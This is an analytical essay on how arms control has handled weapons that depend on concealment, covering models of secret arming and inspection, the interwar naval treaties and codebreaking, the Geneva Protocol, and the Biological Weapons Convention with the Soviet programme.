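# What arms control achieved for weapons that depended on concealment

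## What makes a weapon depend on concealment, and why that obstructs limits

In arms control, rival states agree to limit how many weapons they own, which kinds they build, or what they may do with them. It has worked best for weapons that an opponent can see, such as ballistic missiles in underground silos. The other side can count the silos in satellite photographs. This does little to reduce the missiles' value, because they deter an attack only if the would-be attacker knows they are there. By contrast, a state that finds a flaw in an opponent's software can use it to read messages or disable a machine only until the opponent learns of the flaw and patches it.

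A concealment-dependent capability is a weapon, sensor or intelligence method that loses much of its value once an opponent knows how it works or where it is. Examples include software exploits, submarines that rely on silence and many techniques for intercepting communications. Biological weapons fit less neatly, but they qualify because a defender who knows the agent can prepare for it. Governments have tried to limit such capabilities for more than a century. The difficulty, which advanced AI now raises too, is that the owners do not want anyone to count or inspect what they have.

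Disclosure here means revealing the hidden capability itself to another party, not just admitting that it exists. A government can say that it owns attack submarines, or that its agencies break into foreign networks, without giving an opponent anything it can use. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. States do part of this with national technical means, which are their own satellites, listening posts and other sensors that work without entering the other side's territory. They need the other side's cooperation to check anything those sensors miss.

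### When states reveal a hidden capability

Nearly every military operation gains something from secrecy, so Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, define the category by whether a capability still works after an opponent learns about it. A new tank does, while what they call a "clandestine capability" may not work at all. Their title comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has secretly built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. The machine could not deter an attack while it was secret, but unlike a software exploit, it would have worked just as well after an announcement. The owner of an exploit can stay silent and get no political benefit from it. It can claim to have the capability but withhold the details, in which case the opponent may well disbelieve the claim. Or it can demonstrate the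 exploit, which convinces the opponent but also shows what to repair.

Long, a political scientist who had moved to the Pentagon's Joint Staff, explained how states choose whether to reveal a clandestine capability in a podcast interview, International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). He and Green consider how unique the capability is, meaning whether its owner has other ways of doing the same job, and how easily the opponent can fix the weakness it exploits. If the capability is unique and the opponent could neutralise it with a few lines of code, its owner keeps it secret for as long as possible. An owner with several substitutes, facing an opponent who would need years to respond, can reveal the capability. Where only one of those conditions holds, the decision depends on guesses about how long the opponent would take to fix the weakness.

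Green and Long give one example of a capability that was easy to counter and one of a capability that was hard to counter. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic-warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could have fixed the vulnerability fairly easily, and the United States kept the programme secret. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the Reagan administration released American intercepts of Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The release revealed a means of listening, but the United States had others, and changing procedures and encryption across the Soviet air-defence forces would have been slow and expensive. Green and Long offer this as a probable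 reason for the decision, but the record they cite is not conclusive.

Whether a state reveals a capability also depends on timing. In a major war it will use what it has. In a crisis, Long argues, revealing a capability achieves little unless the state can secure a lasting political gain, because the opponent can back down, repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. He and Green therefore expect most of the benefit in long peacetime rivalries, where a glimpse of a capability can push an opponent into spending money badly or giving up a line of competition. Their main case is the American ability to find Soviet missile submarines. The United States guarded it closely in the 1960s but spoke about it much more freely in the 1980s, when officials had come to doubt that Soviet industry could build truly quiet boats. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, conclude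 from this history that states generally signal a capability more readily when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the opponent can respond.

James Holmes, a professor of maritime strategy at the US Naval War College, thinks the choice is less stark than that. In *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020), he distinguishes a capability from the device that provides it. A navy can persuade others that it can hit ships at a given distance while hiding the missile's technical data. Holmes adds that secrecy has a military drawback, because crews who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly or find that it fails. He also wants more attention to deception, which Green and Long had already discussed in their 2017 essay. They describe how the United States in the 1980s let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding it false information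 about how they worked.

An owner that reveals capabilities voluntarily chooses when, to whom and how much to reveal, and picks capabilities it can accept losing. An arms control agreement with inspections takes away most of that choice. It also has to cover the capabilities that are unique and easily countered, which an owner would never reveal voluntarily.

### A model of the bargain

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman work out formally when a state can accept inspection. Arming took about 2.2% of world output in 2016, and two rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to hold back. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, only partly accounts for why rivals fail to agree, because a state can dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect it. They try to explain why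 states so often refuse inspection.

In the model, two states divide a disputed good, such as territory or influence, over an unlimited number of periods. One state may arm, and the other monitors it. In each period the monitoring state either proposes a division or takes a costly action, such as war, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to invest secretly in new arms. If the investment fails, the monitoring state may or may not see a sign of the attempt, but it never sees signs of a programme that does not exist.

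Without a deal, the arming state invests in weapons and refuses outside scrutiny, and its rival fights, arms in return or tolerates it. The proofs in the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* show that the arming state refuses scrutiny because openness would leave it worse off in a fight. It is not trying to hide the fact that it is arming, which both sides already expect.

A closed deal is a limit that each side checks only with its own intelligence. The monitoring state offers a more generous division in return for restraint, and withdraws the offer if it catches the other side cheating. Such a deal is possible when

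δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W−V]

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Here k is the cost of one period's investment in arms, and λ (lambda) is the chance that the investment succeeds within that period. W is what the arming state can expect from then on if it has the new weapon, and V is what it can expect if the deal has collapsed and it has no new weapon. The difference W−V is the gain from successful cheating. This gain arrives one period later, so δ (delta), a number just below 1, discounts it.

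The left side is the expected penalty. S is the surplus the deal creates, which is the value both sides save by avoiding arms spending and conflict. It is also the most the monitoring state could offer for compliance before it would do better to walk away. The cheat loses this reward if the new weapon appears, which has chance λ, or if the attempt fails and the monitoring state detects it. The chance of detecting a failed attempt is τ (tau), so the chance of this second outcome is τ(1−λ).

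A state that complies keeps the deal's full value, which is at most V + S. A state that cheats loses k, then gains W with probability λ. Otherwise, it gets V if its rival detects the attempt and V + S if its rival does not. The inequality above comes from requiring the value of complying to be at least the expected value of cheating, then cancelling the terms that appear on both sides.

For example, if δ is 0.95, S is 2, k is 0.2, W−V is 8, and secret arming has a 0.1 chance of success per period, the temptation is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8, or 0.56. The penalty is 0.19 + 1.71τ, which reaches 0.56 when τ is about 0.22. A state that would notice about 22% of failed attempts in each period could therefore support a closed deal. The required detection rate rises quickly as arming gets easier.

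| Chance of success per period (λ) | Temptation to cheat | Penalty if detection were certain | Detection rate needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.90 | about 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 1.90 | about 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 2.08 | 1.90 | no rate is enough |

The example holds S and W−V fixed to isolate the effect of λ. In the full model, both can change with λ, so the figures show only the effect's direction and rough scale. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum detection rate the transparency requirement. It rises when a state can arm quickly and when the new weapon would matter a lot. Intelligence services find it harder to meet when the weapon resembles something civilian. Coe and Vaynman say that warships should be easier to limit in a closed deal than cyber weapons of similar impact.

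The bottom row of the table appears to contradict their result that two states could always reach a deal if monitoring gave away nothing of military use, however strong the temptation to cheat. That result depends on the assumption that periods are short, so that λ and k are small. A period is the time the monitoring state needs to notice something and react. When λ is 0.3, a cheat has almost one chance in three of finishing before even a perfect observer can respond. If the monitoring state could look and react twice as often, with the chance of success and the cost of arming spread evenly over the two halves of each period, the deal would become possible again at a detection rate of about 0.52 per half-period. Whether the assumption is harmless depends on the weapon, since a battleship takes years to build but a small team may need only weeks to produce a working exploit.

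Two further assumptions fit poorly with capabilities that depend on concealment. Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns at once when an attempt to arm succeeds, which is reasonable for a nuclear test but much less so for a stockpile of software flaws. If a successful cheat could hide its new weapon and keep collecting the reward for compliance, the λ on the left-hand side would drop out, and the detection rates in the table would rise from 0.22 to about 0.33 and from 0.62 to about 0.87. They also assume that both sides know every quantity in the model except whether the other is secretly investing. With hidden capabilities, each side may be badly wrong about the stakes, which is the problem Green and Long began with.

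### Why opening up can make things worse

When a state's own intelligence cannot meet the transparency requirement, the two sides can try an open deal, in which the inspected side helps verify the limit by allowing inspections, exchanging data or permitting overflights. Cooperation raises the detection rate, but it may also give the inspecting state information useful in a war or an arms race, such as where to aim, whom to recruit or which stocks have run low.

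An open deal must therefore also meet a security requirement. Either side can leave the deal. The inspecting state can use what it has learned to attack, or arm to exploit the weakness it has found. The inspected state can expel the inspectors and start arming openly. If these two options are together worth more than the whole disputed good, no division of it can keep both sides in the deal. Access good enough to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses an opponent can exploit, a problem called the transparency-security trade-off. More openness makes leaving more attractive to the inspecting state, so the security requirement sets a maximum level of openness, while the transparency requirement sets a minimum. When the trade-off is severe, the minimum exceeds the maximum and no deal is possible.

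How much a country risks by admitting inspectors depends on what is being limited and on the country itself. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick and small in scale, and a state can disguise it as tests of ordinary explosives. It could also happen at many military bases, so inspectors would need to enter far more places. A country with a free press and privately owned factories risks less from inspectors than one where the army runs the factories and also protects the regime.

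Most of this concerns secrets near the thing being inspected, but when a capability depends on concealment, the capability itself is the secret. If an inspector had to see a state's software exploits to confirm that it held only ten, the inspection would make all ten useless. Fewer visits or a shorter list of sites would not help much.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on great-power arms talks between the world wars, Iraq after 1990, and the Cold War. Their neatest comparisons come from the Cold War. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, while the similar Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded in 1972, after better satellites had made a closed deal possible. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles was an open deal, reached after the two sides changed the method of inspection. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections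 at any time and place, but American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. The later version let inspectors watch a single production facility, using a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. This is called managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits on what inspectors may see, such as covered equipment or measurements that return only yes or no.

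The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of world military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races but not how many failures the trade-off caused, and other scholars explain the shortage of agreements differently. Some point mainly to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks win those arguments because the trade-off rules out inspections strict enough to satisfy them. Others stress that American leaders believed in nuclear superiority, or preferred limits on weapons in which the Soviet Union led. Coe and Vaynman answer the point about superiority by arguing that a state seeking an advantage should still want it at the lowest cost. This answer is weaker when the advantage is secret, because a state cannot get much in return for giving up something the other side does not know it has.

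### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Detection and exposure matter in the model, but it does not identify which technologies will cause trouble. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) tries to identify them using two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by physical features, how far military and civilian development overlap, deployment patterns, and how fast an owner could convert a civilian version. Integration is how widely a technology is used across a country's forces and economy, and so how much an inspector might learn by accident. They judge it by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit.

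When a technology is hard to recognise (low distinguishability), states need more monitoring. When it is widespread and has many uses (high integration), monitoring is more dangerous. Agreement is most likely when a technology is easy to recognise and has few uses. If it is hard to recognise but isolated, as nuclear technology is, states may accept intrusive inspection because inspectors will learn little about anything else. If it is easy to recognise but widespread, states can rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors see. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone", where they expect almost no agreements.

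They apply the scheme to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution, and split some into periods. Their appendix classifies the biological, cyber and naval cases as follows.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | Outcome recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology, 1915–1953 | Low | Low | Low | Ban on use, no verification |
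| Biotechnology, 1953–2020 | Low | Low | High | Ban on possession, no verification |
| Cyber weapons, 1969–2020 | Low | High | High | Proposals, no arms control agreement |
| Metal-hulled surface ships, 1869–2020 | High | High | High | Limits checked by national intelligence |
| Submarines, 1866–2020 | High | High | Low | Limits checked by national intelligence or restricted inspection |

The overlap between attack and defense is clearest in cyber, where both use the same tools. Vaynman and Volpe cite Nmap, a freely available program that either side can use to scan networks for weak points. In biology, vaccine research and weapons research can share organisms, equipment and methods. Biological weapons stayed in small, isolated military units, but the surrounding science spread through medicine and industry after the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, and especially after genetic engineering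 arrived in the 1970s. As a result, inspection threatened commercial secrets as well as military ones.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is an awkward case for the theory because it bans possession in or near the dead zone, where the theory predicts almost no agreement. Vaynman and Volpe count it as moderate support because it has no verification and the Soviet Union violated it. That seems generous. They concede that other factors were at work, because American officials saw little military benefit in the weapons and expected the Soviet Union to have little reason to cheat. The scheme deliberately leaves out such motives, along with the balance of power and domestic politics, to isolate the effect of technology. It is therefore more useful for judging how hard a limit would be to check than for explaining whether anyone wanted the weapon.

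Its coverage also has a gap, because Vaynman and Volpe exclude technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as code-breaking and stealth. It has no separate entry for signals intelligence or for quieting, which reduces the noise a submarine makes and so the distance at which others can hear it. The high score for submarines means only that an observer can tell a naval boat from a research vessel, not that anyone can find the boat once it has dived.

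### Limits that leave the secret alone

States have looked for rules that do not require inspection. A use ban forbids using a capability, or using it on certain targets, but does not restrict possession. Violations may be visible when they happen, but by then the harm is done. Under a non-concealment rule, a state promises not to hide a particular signal or activity from the other side's national technical means. This lets the other side monitor the activity without sending inspectors, but only if the activity gives off a signal.

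Some restraint involves no treaty. In a parallel unilateral pledge, a state announces that it will hold back, and a rival sometimes does the same. Either can reverse course without breaking an agreement, and neither has promised to let the other check. Supply denial keeps a capability from others by controlling the equipment or knowledge needed to build it. The target need not consent, but the suppliers have to act together and give up sales.

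### How to judge whether a limit worked

The first step in judging whether a limit worked is to establish whether states changed their behaviour, for example by closing a programme, stopping an operation, building fewer boats or keeping forces out of an area. A signed text is weak evidence of this. When a capability is hidden, better evidence may arrive decades late, from defectors and opened archives.

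Even if a state's behaviour changed after an agreement, it might have changed anyway. A state may give up a weapon because it has proved useless or too expensive, and then lose nothing by signing a treaty against it. Vaynman and Volpe note that the United States had already decided to end its biological weapons programme before it agreed to the 1972 convention, so the programme's closure is poor evidence that the treaty changed behaviour. It would be better evidence if, soon after an agreement, a state gave up something it still valued and had no other good reason to do so.

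The remaining question is whether anyone had to disclose the hidden capability. Disclosure here means that another party learns enough about how the capability works, or where it is, to start building a defence against it. Admitting that the capability exists, or accepting a rule about its use, does not count.

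## Limits between the world wars, 1921 to 1945

In November 1921 delegates from the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy met in Washington to stop a race to build battleships. The treaty they signed the following February became the most successful arms limit of the interwar years, and it provided for no inspection. During the conference, American codebreakers read Japan's instructions to its delegates, and a committee on chemical warfare concluded that governments could not restrict the manufacture of poison gas.

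### Ships that nobody could hide

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, kept his plan secret until the opening session, when he proposed that the naval powers scrap many battleships, including some still under construction, and stop building new ones. The resulting Washington Naval Treaty capped each country's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons. The totals below come from the British foreign ministry's official text, FCDO (1924).

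| Country | Capital ship limit (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

This was a closed deal, and the intelligence it depended on was easy to get. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard where spies and reporters could see it. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's confidence that it would soon hear of a new battleship "from one source or another", and American and French officials thought much the same. Rivals would have had time to start building their own battleships long before a secret one could join a fleet.

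The treaty did change behaviour. The three largest navies scrapped ships they had already built or begun, and the United States gave up the most, according to the historian John Ferris (2015) in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*. He adds that the United States was unwilling to spend money on sea power and fell behind even in the classes of ship that the treaty did not limit. The United States would therefore have shown some restraint even without the treaty, but thrift alone would probably not have led three countries to scrap half-built battleships at the same time.

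Competition moved to cruisers, smaller ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to settle the matter. In London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, with 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. In Article 1 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*), the signatories also promised not to begin any replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936.

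Foreign observers could count a navy's ships and guns, but they could not weigh a ship, as Japan's heavy cruisers showed. In 1932 the Admiralty thought it could establish how many ships a navy had and how big their guns were without inspection. It accepted that spies would miss small breaches of the tonnage limits but expected them to catch a large one. Ferris writes that Japan's modern heavy cruisers were about a third heavier than Japan declared, and that neither Britain nor the United States knew. The excess came to some 35,000 tons, as much as one battleship of the maximum size. Ferris leaves open whether Japan cheated or its designers, working without foreign help for the first time, misjudged the weight.

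### Why armies and air forces escaped limits

On land and in the air, there was much less to count. A country with conscription could turn civilians into soldiers at short notice, and a factory that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. The Washington conference's committee on aircraft concluded that nobody could effectively limit the number of planes or pilots (Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025). Any limit would have needed inspectors. There was a precedent in Germany, where Allied officials closely supervised disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles. Both Britain and France thought the supervision worked, but Germany had just lost a war and was in no position to refuse it.

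Britain was free to refuse inspection, and documents that Coe and Vaynman cite show why it did. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far some stocks of war material had dwindled. Britain could accept the risk of low stocks only while other countries did not know about them. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, called the shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had guaranteed France against German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop trusting the guarantee if it saw how little was in store. American officials similarly worried about what Japan might learn of the defences of the Philippines, then an American possession. France, however, would not accept limits on land or air forces without inspection.

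Britain was hiding a shortage, so it had reason to keep inspectors out even if it intended to obey every limit. The talks produced no agreement on land or air forces.

### Reading Japan's instructions

The American codebreaking office, the Cipher Bureau, had opened in 1919 with money from the State and War Departments. It operated in New York under the cover of a company that compiled commercial codes. Its head, Herbert Yardley, was a former State Department code clerk. By February 1920 his staff had translated their first Japanese diplomatic message.

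At the Washington conference, Japan wanted capital-ship tonnage equal to 70% of the American total, while the United States and Britain wanted to limit it to 60%. On 28 November 1921, Tokyo told its chief delegate that he could accept 60% if pressed. The bureau had decoded the telegram by 2 December, according to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a National Security Agency (NSA) history. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan gave way about a week later.

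The difference between the two ratios was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the maximum size. Naval officers on both sides thought it might decide a war. It is less certain that the codebreakers secured this advantage. Ferris points out that the United States and Britain both demanded 60% and had strong bargaining positions, and that the *New York Times* had guessed how far Japan would go. Japan also had its own reasons to settle. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, its chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet as well. Some of the bureau's translations arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already printed, though the NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) argues that even these helped to confirm or refute press reports. The telegram probably gave Hughes the confidence to wait for a result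 he had a fair chance of getting anyway.

Japan could hardly have asked for limits on the codebreaking, since it did not know that the Americans were reading its messages.

### Stimson withdraws the money

By 1929 the bureau had shrunk to six people, and the telegraph companies had become reluctant to hand over messages. Henry Stimson, the new secretary of state, withdrew his department's funding from 1 November, which closed the bureau. The usual explanation is that he objected on moral grounds, based on a remark attributed to him that "gentlemen do not read each other's mail". The NSA considers the budget a likelier reason, and Yardley later believed that President Hoover had given the order. In his memoirs, Stimson did not deny the moral motive, but he distinguished between peace and war. He made heavy use of decoded messages as secretary of war during the Second World War.

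The closure did not end American codebreaking. The Army was already discussing moving its codebreaking to the Signal Corps on 18 March 1929, ten days before Stimson took office, so his decision did not prompt the move. The new Signal Intelligence Service took over Yardley's files and hired its first three junior cryptanalysts in April 1930. Officially they were training for war, not reading foreign messages in peacetime, but the Signal Corps was willing to accept any intelligence the training produced, according to NSA's *Signal Intelligence Service* (2021). The Navy had its own signals intelligence unit throughout. For a few years, the United States did give up its office for reading foreign diplomatic messages.

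No rival reciprocated. Stimson made no public pledge, and other governments could not match a restraint they had not heard about. Just months later, at the London conference, Britain's Government Code and Cypher School read the messages of the American, Japanese, French and Italian delegations. Ferris thinks this made a real difference. Robert Craigie, the chief British negotiator, used the decoded messages to work out what Washington and Tokyo would accept, and quietly suggested that the United States delay building three of its heavy cruisers. The delay became part of the final bargain.

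Stimson lost little from the British advantage, because British officials told him much of what they had learned without revealing how. Ferris adds that a negotiator in Stimson's position could have suffered heavily if the host had been hostile.

Yardley did more than Stimson to damage American access to Japanese messages. Out of work, he published *The American Black Chamber* in 1931, describing his methods and printing decoded messages. Japan's foreign ministry asked for 138 copies to warn its embassies, and soon began replacing its manual codes with cipher machines. That October the US Navy reported that a foreign power had completely changed its systems, and that its own entire staff would need at least two years to reconstruct them. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* attributes the change to the new Japanese machines. It also quotes a 1920 letter in which Yardley predicted that Japan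 might make such a change if it learned that Americans could read its messages.

### A ban on using gas

The committee on chemical warfare at Washington had much the same difficulty as the committee on aircraft. Industry used several of the war gases in peacetime, and the committee saw no way to supervise research. It therefore recommended protecting only cities and other large groups of civilians, which would have left armies free to gas each other. The American delegation rejected this and secured a general ban on use in a separate treaty. That treaty never came into force because France, which objected to its rules on submarines, refused to ratify it.

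In 1921 Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician then representing South Africa at the League of Nations, proposed asking the world's scientists to publish their discoveries about poison gas. He argued that if every country had the knowledge, nobody would gain much by using it. The following year, the League's committee on intellectual cooperation replied that it could suggest no way of persuading scientists to publish, as Zanders describes.

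The successful attempt began at a conference on the arms trade in Geneva in 1925, where the United States proposed a ban on exporting gas for war. Countries without a chemical industry objected that they would have no gas while their neighbours could go on making it. The delegates also had no good way to tell a military shipment from an industrial one. They agreed to ban the use of gas instead, and Poland persuaded them to include bacteriological weapons. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, who led the Polish delegation, warned that a state could produce these more easily and cheaply than gas, and in complete secrecy.

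The Geneva Protocol, which came into force in 1928, bound its parties only towards one another. Many joined with a reservation that released them if an enemy, or an enemy's ally, broke the rule first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, concludes that this made the Protocol an agreement not to use the banned weapons first. The Protocol had no provisions for verification, and it allowed states to develop, make and store as much gas as they liked. Governments that reserved the right to retaliate also had a reason to keep gas to retaliate with. Zanders notes in a study of the Protocol that the countries that had used gas in the First World War continued their programmes. A ban on possessing biological weapons followed only in 1972.

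Even the stricter rule that the Treaty of Versailles imposed on Germany, which forbade it to make or possess poison gas, did not last. *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* (The National Interest, 2017) reports that both Germany and Britain held vast stocks during the Second World War.

### Why the European armies held back

Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1936, and Japan used it in China. Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the Geneva Protocol, so the Italian attacks clearly violated it. Japan had signed but did not ratify until 1970. Yet the main European armies, which had far larger stocks, did not use gas against each other on the battlefield.

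Fear of retaliation fits this pattern well, since Germany and Britain could each expect a reply in kind, while Ethiopia could not give one. EuropeNow's 2024 review of *Holding Their Breath*, Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied policy, reports that the Allies planned to use gas only if the enemy did so first, and that the Axis powers knew the Allies had it. But deterrence does not explain every case. The American Legion's *The World's Red Line* points to many wars in which a side with chemical weapons did not use them against an opponent that had none.

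Germany was also less ready to use gas than its stocks suggest. Many of its newest agents were not available in deliverable form when the war began (Legro 2000, *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*). Early victories with ordinary weapons made gas seem less necessary, and raw materials ran short. These factors help explain German policy, but not American policy in the Pacific, where one American general considered gas the most promising weapon against Japanese troops in caves.

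The United States had not ratified the Protocol either, and did not until 1975, so a treaty obligation cannot explain its restraint. Revulsion may have played a part. Brown's *Chemical Warfare* (1968), a study of American policy from 1919 to 1945, discusses psychological restraints alongside political, military and economic ones. Neither law nor revulsion prevented gas attacks in Ethiopia or China. In Europe their effect is hard to separate from that of deterrence, because a country keeping a promise not to use gas first would have behaved the same way as one that feared retaliation.

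The Protocol therefore deserves at most part of the credit. Deterrence required little disclosure, since each side only had to believe that the other had gas. Hidden stocks may even have helped prevent gas warfare in Europe, but they gave governments no basis for agreeing on how much gas each could own. The great powers agreed on such limits only for warships, which they could count from outside.

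## The ban on biological weapons and the Soviet programme, 1969 to 1994

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, both lethal and incapacitating. He asked for nothing in return, and no agreement required the decision, since the Geneva Protocol covered only the weapons' use. The American programme had just begun to deliver usable weapons after 25 years of work.

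### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

The official American reason for giving up biological weapons was that they were too "unpredictable", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history of the American programme. Their effects depend on the weather and take days to appear, so a commander could not easily plan around them. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would do so.

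Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, also argued that American research would show poorer states how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction, and that a rich nuclear power had the most to lose if such a weapon spread. Nixon was therefore giving up weapons he valued little, and he had a reason to want other countries to lose interest in them too.

In February 1970 President Nixon extended the ban to toxins, poisons produced by living things. The Army destroyed its stocks, mostly in 1971 and 1972, with American and foreign reporters watching, but kept a defensive research programme. The National Cancer Institute took over laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and the production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas became a centre for toxicology.

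In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four through some of the buildings that the cancer institute was converting. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) reports that he complained the visit was superficial. His complaint was reasonable, because visiting an abandoned laboratory could not rule out that the work had moved elsewhere. Soviet officials later claimed that it had moved to universities and private companies.

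The United States disclosed military secrets through carelessness. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, criticises the Defense Department for publishing technical details of its weapons in reports of 1962 and 1972, which the Soviet Union apparently obtained and copied. In 2001, about three decades too late, the government reclassified many such papers.

### A ban on purposes

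Britain, which had abandoned its offensive biological programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Earlier negotiations had combined them with chemical weapons, which many armies still wanted to keep. The Soviet Union opposed separating the two until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

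| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I | Never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them | Does not mention research |
| II | Destroy existing stocks or divert them to peaceful use within nine months | Nobody checks the destruction |
| III | Do not transfer such items or help others to acquire them | Each exporter judges the buyer |
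| IV | Enforce the ban at home | Each government chooses how |
| V | Consult other members and cooperate to resolve problems | No duty to admit inspectors |
| VI | Members may complain to the United Nations Security Council and must cooperate with any investigation it starts | A permanent member can veto the investigation |

Article I bans any agent held without a peaceful purpose, rather than listing forbidden organisms. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. It kept the treaty from going out of date because it covered organisms that scientists had not yet learned to make. But vaccine and weapons research can use the same organisms, so an inspector would have to work out what the owner intended.

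The treaty did not provide for inspectors. According to Leitenberg, the American and Soviet negotiators removed two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. The historian Nicholas Sims, whom Vaynman and Volpe quote, writes that the drafters left verification out because the Soviet Union would not have accepted on-site inspection. The drafters also understood that inspectors would have to enter many hospitals, universities and companies.

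### Why London and Washington accepted it

The British government always acknowledged that compliance with the ban could not be checked. Fred Mulley, its disarmament minister, told the Geneva negotiators in the late 1960s that verification in the usual sense was impossible. He argued that they could either accept new obligations without it or do nothing about the danger. Britain no longer had an offensive programme to give up, so even a treaty that only weakly constrained other states looked like a gain.

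American leaders expected less of the treaty, and White House recordings suggest that Nixon gave it little weight. On the day of the signing, he told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that it was "silly" and meant nothing.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state needs to detect less cheating when the gain from cheating is small. The United States saw little use for biological weapons itself and assumed that the Soviet Union would gain almost nothing by cheating. If that had been true, even poor intelligence would have been enough. But the United States had little evidence of how much Soviet leaders valued the weapons. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that it might never have accepted the Convention had it understood Soviet intentions better.

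### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet programme began in 1928, and Soviet leaders had long preferred to deny it. When Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said publicly in 1938 that the country was "fully prepared" to answer a biological attack in kind, the Kremlin regarded the remark as a serious indiscretion. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved what Leitenberg calls a massive expansion of the programme.

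The documents behind the decision remain secret, and the scientists who later talked to Western researchers were too junior to have seen them. Zilinskas has pieced together a likely account from their interviews and memoirs. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had for decades backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, wanted money to catch up. He reportedly proposed a weapons programme modelled on the Soviet nuclear project. Zilinskas repeats a possibly apocryphal remark by Ovchinnikov that the Central Committee would refuse to pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon.

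Ovchinnikov needed an ally in the armed forces and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, who already ran the biological programme. Some defence officials thought the programme was ineffective and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. A similar argument had persuaded Nixon, but in Moscow the programme's supporters won. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left most military decisions to the defence ministry, and the armed forces were inclined to pursue any technology they thought the United States might be developing.

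Zilinskas concludes that Soviet planners saw an advantage in secret weapons because an opponent who did not know about them could not prepare to resist them. But weapons kept secret could not deter anyone, and after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, it could not announce them without admitting a violation. Officials gave the programme a higher classification than the nuclear one.

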